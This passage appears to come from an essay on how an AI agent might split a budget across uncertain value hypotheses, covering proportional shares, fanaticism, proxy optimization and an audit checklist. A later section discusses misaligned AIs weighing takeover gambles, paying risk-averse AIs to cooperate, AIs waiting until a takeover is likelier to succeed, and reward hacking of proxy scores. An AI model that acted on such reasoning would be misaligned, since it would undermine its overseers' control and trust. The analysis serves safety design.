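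Armstrong then makes returns diminish very slowly. After $n$ turns in a square, the next turn there is worth $1/(\ln n + 1)$, which is about 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.07 after a million. He also has the robot discount later rewards, since otherwise it has no best policy. The robot now keeps returning to both squares, as long as it has some credence in each reward.

This supports splitting, but not proportional shares. Ignoring travel and discounting, a robot with credences of 60% and 40% would spend about 1,650 turns on the left, or 94% of its time, by the time it had spent 100 on the right. Returns have to diminish faster than they do here for the shares to match the credences.

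Splitting is therefore right only if the true values have diminishing returns, and the agent has to be told that they do. Armstrong thinks human values have diminishing returns, since a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun would not be as good as one with both. He suspects that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know their values work this way but write down linear rewards. An agent that takes those rewards literally will concentrate its budget on one value instead of splitting it.

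A reader of the post objected that designers may not know how fast returns diminish, and that averaging over the possibilities lets the slowest rate dominate. The reply suggested rescaling the candidate curves before averaging them. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between two aims, with credences of 60% and 40%, and thinks that spending $x$ units on an aim is equally likely to produce a value of $x$ or $\sqrt{x}$. If it averages the curves without rescaling, the second aim gets less than one unit. If it first rescales them so that the full budget has a value of 1 on both, the second aim gets about 14.5 units.

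### Protection against fanaticism

Proportional shares are attractive mainly because they limit the influence of a very unlikely hypothesis. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room contains a collapsed person, and the other has a 50% chance of containing four residents. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a deontological theory that treats leaving someone in obvious danger as a grave wrong.

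| Room | Utilitarian score (99%) | Deontological score (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Averaging sends the robot to the right, although the robot is 99% confident in a theory that prefers the left. The deontological theory would determine the robot's choice at any credence above about one in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that averaging is as fanatical as their definition allows.

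A fire service with 100 units to spend could divide them between equipment for the two kinds of rescue, whereas the robot can't divide itself between the rooms. If the same scores applied in proportion to spending, averaging would put all 100 units into the kind of rescue that the deontological theory favours, while the proportional rule would put one unit into it.

A hypothesis can also dominate the budget because it is easy to satisfy. Armstrong warns that if an agent has many candidate goals, some will be much easier to optimize than others, and the agent will put its effort into those. Suppose an agent has 60% credence that it should help people flourish and 1% that it should raise a number in a database that records flourishing. If a unit of money does 1,000 times as much for the number as for flourishing, averaging linear values favours the database by 10 to 0.6. Armstrong's remedy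 is again to rescale the goals. Log utility makes this unnecessary because differences in efficiency don't affect the shares. Flourishing gets 60 times as much money as the database.

Even with log utility, a theory with an enormous weight would get almost the whole budget. At a weight of 9,000, the deontological theory would get 98.9% of the fire service's budget, so protection against this depends on the designer's decision to give all the hypotheses equal weight.

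### When the stakes really differ

That decision is a mistake if one hypothesis really has more at stake. Suppose a rescue service has 100 hours of search time. It has 90% credence that a distress call came from a boat with one person aboard, and 10% that it came from a ferry in another area with 100 people aboard. Each hour in the right area saves 1% of those aboard. Dividing the hours 90/10 saves 1.81 people on average, while spending all of them on the ferry saves 10.

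This is uncertainty about facts, and every hypothesis counts lives in the same way, so the service should average. A defender of the default can say that the proportional rule is only for disagreements about values, where there may be no common scale. But some moral disagreements also seem to involve different stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that wanting a rule to respond to stakes conflicts with wanting it to avoid comparisons between theories. Similarly, Open Philanthropy distinguishes the worldview most worth acting on from the one most likely to be correct, and the proportional rule depends only on how likely each one is.

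A designer can compromise by using weights but capping them. If no hypothesis can have more than ten times the weight of its rivals, one with 1% credence can get at most about 9% of the budget, and one with a credence of one in a million can get at most about 0.001%. The cap is arbitrary, but it lets the agent respond to moderate differences in stakes without spending most of the budget on a very unlikely hypothesis.

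### No common unit

Ignoring stakes is easier to defend when nobody knows how to compare them. In the running example with linear values, averaging gives everything to poverty if a unit for animals counts as much as 1.9 units for poverty, and everything to animals if it counts as much as 2.1. An agent that averages needs to know that exchange rate, and a small error can redirect the whole budget. Under log utility, raising the weight on animals from 1.9 to 2.1 raises their share only from 45% to 47%. An agent that gives each hypothesis ownership of a share doesn't need an exchange rate.

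The bargaining version of the rule still needs some numbers, because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory has its own numerical scale and handles risk by maximizing expected value. They don't know how to include theories that break this assumption, such as one that judges a gamble by its worst result, and they say that averaging has the same difficulty. Their version also violates the independence axiom. Plain ownership avoids most of these problems, because it only requires knowing how each theory would have its money spent.

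### A simulation of a cautious donor

One simulation supports dividing money between causes even if neither has diminishing returns. In it, a donor can give to two causes, each of which does a fixed but unknown amount of good per unit of money. The donor has logarithmic utility in the total good done, so they dislike risk but don't care which cause the good comes from. The simulation drew the unknown amounts from log-normal distributions, which give mostly moderate values and a few very large ones. It found the best division by averaging utility over 1,000 draws, then repeated this 1,000 times with new distributions to compare three simpler rules.

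| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything to the cause with the higher mean | Closest to the best division most often, but with the largest mean squared error |
| Shares in proportion to the means | Smallest mean squared error, but least often the closest |
| Shares in proportion to the 95th percentiles | Second on both measures |

Concentrating was usually right but sometimes badly wrong. Dividing in proportion to the means usually had some error, but never an extreme one. These results depend on the settings. With a curvature of 0.4 instead of 1, concentrating had a smaller error than the other rules. When the third rule used the 80th percentile instead of the 95th, it did much better than the other two.

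The winning rule in the simulation also isn't quite the proportional rule, because it sets each cause's share by the expected good from that cause. The shares match the credences when exactly one aim matters and all the aims have equal stakes, as in the running example. When stakes differ, the winning rule is fanatical too, and would give the deontological theory 98.9% of the fire service's budget.

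Squared error is also a poor measure of harm. In the running example, 66/33/1 has a smaller squared error from the best division than 70/25/5 does. But under log utility, 66/33/1 loses 13% of the budget, while 70/25/5 loses 3%.

Some people reject caution about the total good done. Suppose a donor can either take a 60% chance of helping two people or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. A sufficiently cautious donor picks the second option, although both people would prefer the first, which gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%. The usual reply is that it is also hard to accept having no caution at all, because such a donor would pay any amount for a gamble with an infinite average payoff, even if it almost always paid very little.

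### The cost if values are linear

If values are linear and stakes are equal, the proportional rule loses a fraction

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{p_{\max}}$$

of what concentrating would achieve, where $p_{\max}$ is the highest credence. In the running example this is 23%. The loss can be much larger when credence is spread thinly. With one hypothesis at 20% and eighty at 1% each, it is 76%. It can never exceed $1 - p_{\max}$, so an agent that is 99% sure of one hypothesis loses at most 1%.

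Treating logarithmic values as linear is usually a worse mistake than the reverse. Even if utility is $\ln(1+x)$, the version with a floor of one unit, giving everything to poverty is as bad as losing 64% of the budget, while proportional shares lose almost nothing. If utility could only be linear or $\ln(1+x)$, proportional shares would have the lower expected loss unless the agent was more than about 73% confident that it was linear, as a small donor in a well-funded field might be.

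### Pushing a proxy too far inside each share

An agent can divide its budget well and still spend the shares badly. It usually can't measure everything that matters under a hypothesis, so it aims at a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on many features and the proxy includes only some of them. When resources are limited, maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the agent could raise the proxy by moving any resources that still supported such a feature.

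In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it started with 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to 4.25. So maximizing a proxy isn't always harmful. Neth shows that maximizing a proxy eventually makes things worse than at the start if some neglected feature starts above its minimum and matters so much that no outcome with that feature at its minimum is as good as the starting point.

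The same thing can happen inside every share of a divided budget. Suppose each aim needs money for something the agent measures, $m$, and something it doesn't, $h$. For poverty, these might be income and health. The good done for each aim is $2\sqrt{mh}$, so splitting a share evenly produces one unit of good per unit of money. The agent divides its 100 units 60/30/10, as log utility recommends, and then tries to raise its measurements.

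| Part of each share spent on $m$ | Measured results | Good done if that aim matters | Equivalent budget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 / 15 / 5 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0% |
| 80% | 48 / 24 / 8 | 48 / 24 / 8 | 20% |
| 90% | 54 / 27 / 9 | 36 / 18 / 6 | 40% |
| 99% | 59 / 30 / 10 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 80% |
| 100% | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100% |

The measured results look best when the agent does no good, whichever hypothesis is right. Even at 90%, the agent loses more than twice the 18% it would lose by ignoring its credences and dividing the budget equally.

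The agent could also hedge between proxies within each share by spending half the money to raise $m$ and half to raise $h$. That solves the problem in this example because the two proxies together cover everything that matters. But if the work also fails without a third thing that neither proxy measures, the good done is zero again. Neth likewise concludes that a set of proxies can help but may still miss features that nobody can measure.

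Splitting the budget also does not limit how hard the agent optimizes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

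The proxy ranks the good output above the mediocre one but gives the rare hack the highest score. Suppose the model generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one output and peaks at 0.84 with four. With 50 outputs, there is a 64% chance that at least one is the hack, and average acceptability falls to 0.58.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that limiting this kind of search works in practice. It calls the method hedging, meaning optimizing less hard rather than spreading a budget. In one setting, the proxy and the true reward disagree only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Once the search covers about 50 responses, choosing the right amount of optimization still raises the expected reward by 10% compared with always keeping the highest-scoring response.

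Such limits matter more as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough, a suitable proxy can improve on the status quo.

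Neth's preferred remedy is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline, which may be hard if its effects are delayed or have several possible causes. It also requires an agent that lets people switch it off.

### An agent that takes the logarithm of its own success

Some people argue that log utility would make a misaligned AI more dangerous. An AI with linear utility in its own resources keeps accepting favourable double-or-nothing bets until it loses everything, so most of its plans fail. An AI with log utility plans carefully and succeeds in most possible futures, so it would do more harm if its goals were bad for people.

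One reply is that failed plans can be disastrous too. A reckless AI might build a device with a 20% chance of opening up other galaxies and an 80% chance of destroying the world. It would also take more gambles. Suppose a gamble would either multiply an AI's resources by a million or cut them to 1% of their current level. An AI with linear utility accepts if the chance of success is above about one in a million, while an AI with log utility accepts only if the chance is above 25%.

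A stronger argument for caution is Forethought's point that people can cheaply pay a risk-averse AI to cooperate. But the AI that preferred a 51% chance of \$394 to a 50% chance of the universe had exponential utility, which has an upper limit that keeps such payments small. Log utility has no upper limit, so deals are cheap with AIs that would probably fail, but not with ones that have an even chance of success. If the universe is worth \$10³⁰, an AI with utility $\ln(1+w)$ in its wealth $w$ would want a 51% chance of about a quarter of the universe in exchange for a 50% chance of all of it. In exchange for a 5% chance of the universe, it would accept a 99% chance of about \$32.

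In the online discussion of Forethought's proposal, critics argued that risk-averse AIs might wait until a takeover was more likely to succeed, whereas reckless ones would try early, fail and give people a warning. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that one of the reckless attempts might succeed. People could also get evidence more safely by giving an AI \$100 to donate to a charity and checking whether it spent the money on something else. Thornley agrees that payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of success, but hopes that earlier AIs can help align it.

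These arguments are about an AI's attitude to its own resources. A designer can choose that attitude separately from the rule for dividing a budget, because maximizing any increasing function of $\sum_i p_i \ln x_i$ gives the same shares when the budget is fixed. An agent can therefore use proportional shares for the money people assign to it without having log utility in its own wealth.

It is unclear whether training can produce such a precise combination. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described an agent with exponential utility in its own resources and trained four language models to fit that description. The models did about as well on a test of risky choices as models trained directly on that test's format, and two of the four did better on unfamiliar choices. Training can therefore influence attitudes to resources, but this experiment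 didn't involve dividing a budget among values.

### A checking procedure

Armstrong ends with four conditions under which people needn't be unduly afraid of Goodhart's law. The agent averages over the possible rewards instead of following the most likely one, the right reward is among them and its probability isn't penalized, the rewards are on comparable scales, and the agent's objective includes any diminishing returns. A designer or auditor considering proportional shares needs to make further checks, in roughly this order.

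| Check | Finding that rules out plain proportional shares | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the doubt about values? | The hypotheses disagree only about facts | Average the outcomes |
| 2. Is the list of hypotheses sound? | An important view is missing, or has too little credence because it is complex | Correct the list and the credences first |
| 3. Are the budget divisible and the aims separate? | The choice is all-or-nothing, or spending on one aim affects another | Look for compromises, and score the combined effects under each hypothesis |
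| 4. How fast do returns diminish at this budget size, counting other funders? | Curvature is below about 0.5 or above about 2 | Recompute the shares, or concentrate if returns are linear |
| 5. Are the stakes similar? | A credible common scale shows large differences | Use weights, with a cap |
| 6. How does the agent spend each share? | It maximizes a proxy hard, with no independent check | Limit the search and set a stopping rule |
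| 7. Can the agent enlarge its own budget? | It can, and it has log utility in the total | Have people fix the budget |

The first three checks come first because the formula solves the wrong problem if any of them fails. The auditor can calculate the loss from mistakes in the fourth and fifth. In the running example, if animals should have twice the weight of the other aims, ignoring this is as bad under log utility as losing 6% of the budget, or 43% if they should have ten times the weight.

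For the sixth check, the auditor needs a measure of success that the agent doesn't optimize. The auditor can let the agent work on a share with increasing effort and compare this measure with the agent's own. If the agent's measure keeps rising while the auditor's falls, the agent shouldn't have that much freedom with any share, however well it divides the budget.

An agent that passes still has to follow the rule in practice, and no experiment has directly tested whether agents do. The auditor can change the credences from 60/30/10 to 30/60/10 and check whether the amounts change to match in each separate run. Listing the poverty hypothesis twice, at 30% each, should leave its total at 60 units. Adding a hypothesis with one-in-a-million credence and enormous claimed stakes should move no more than 0.0001 units, or slightly more if the designer allows capped weights.
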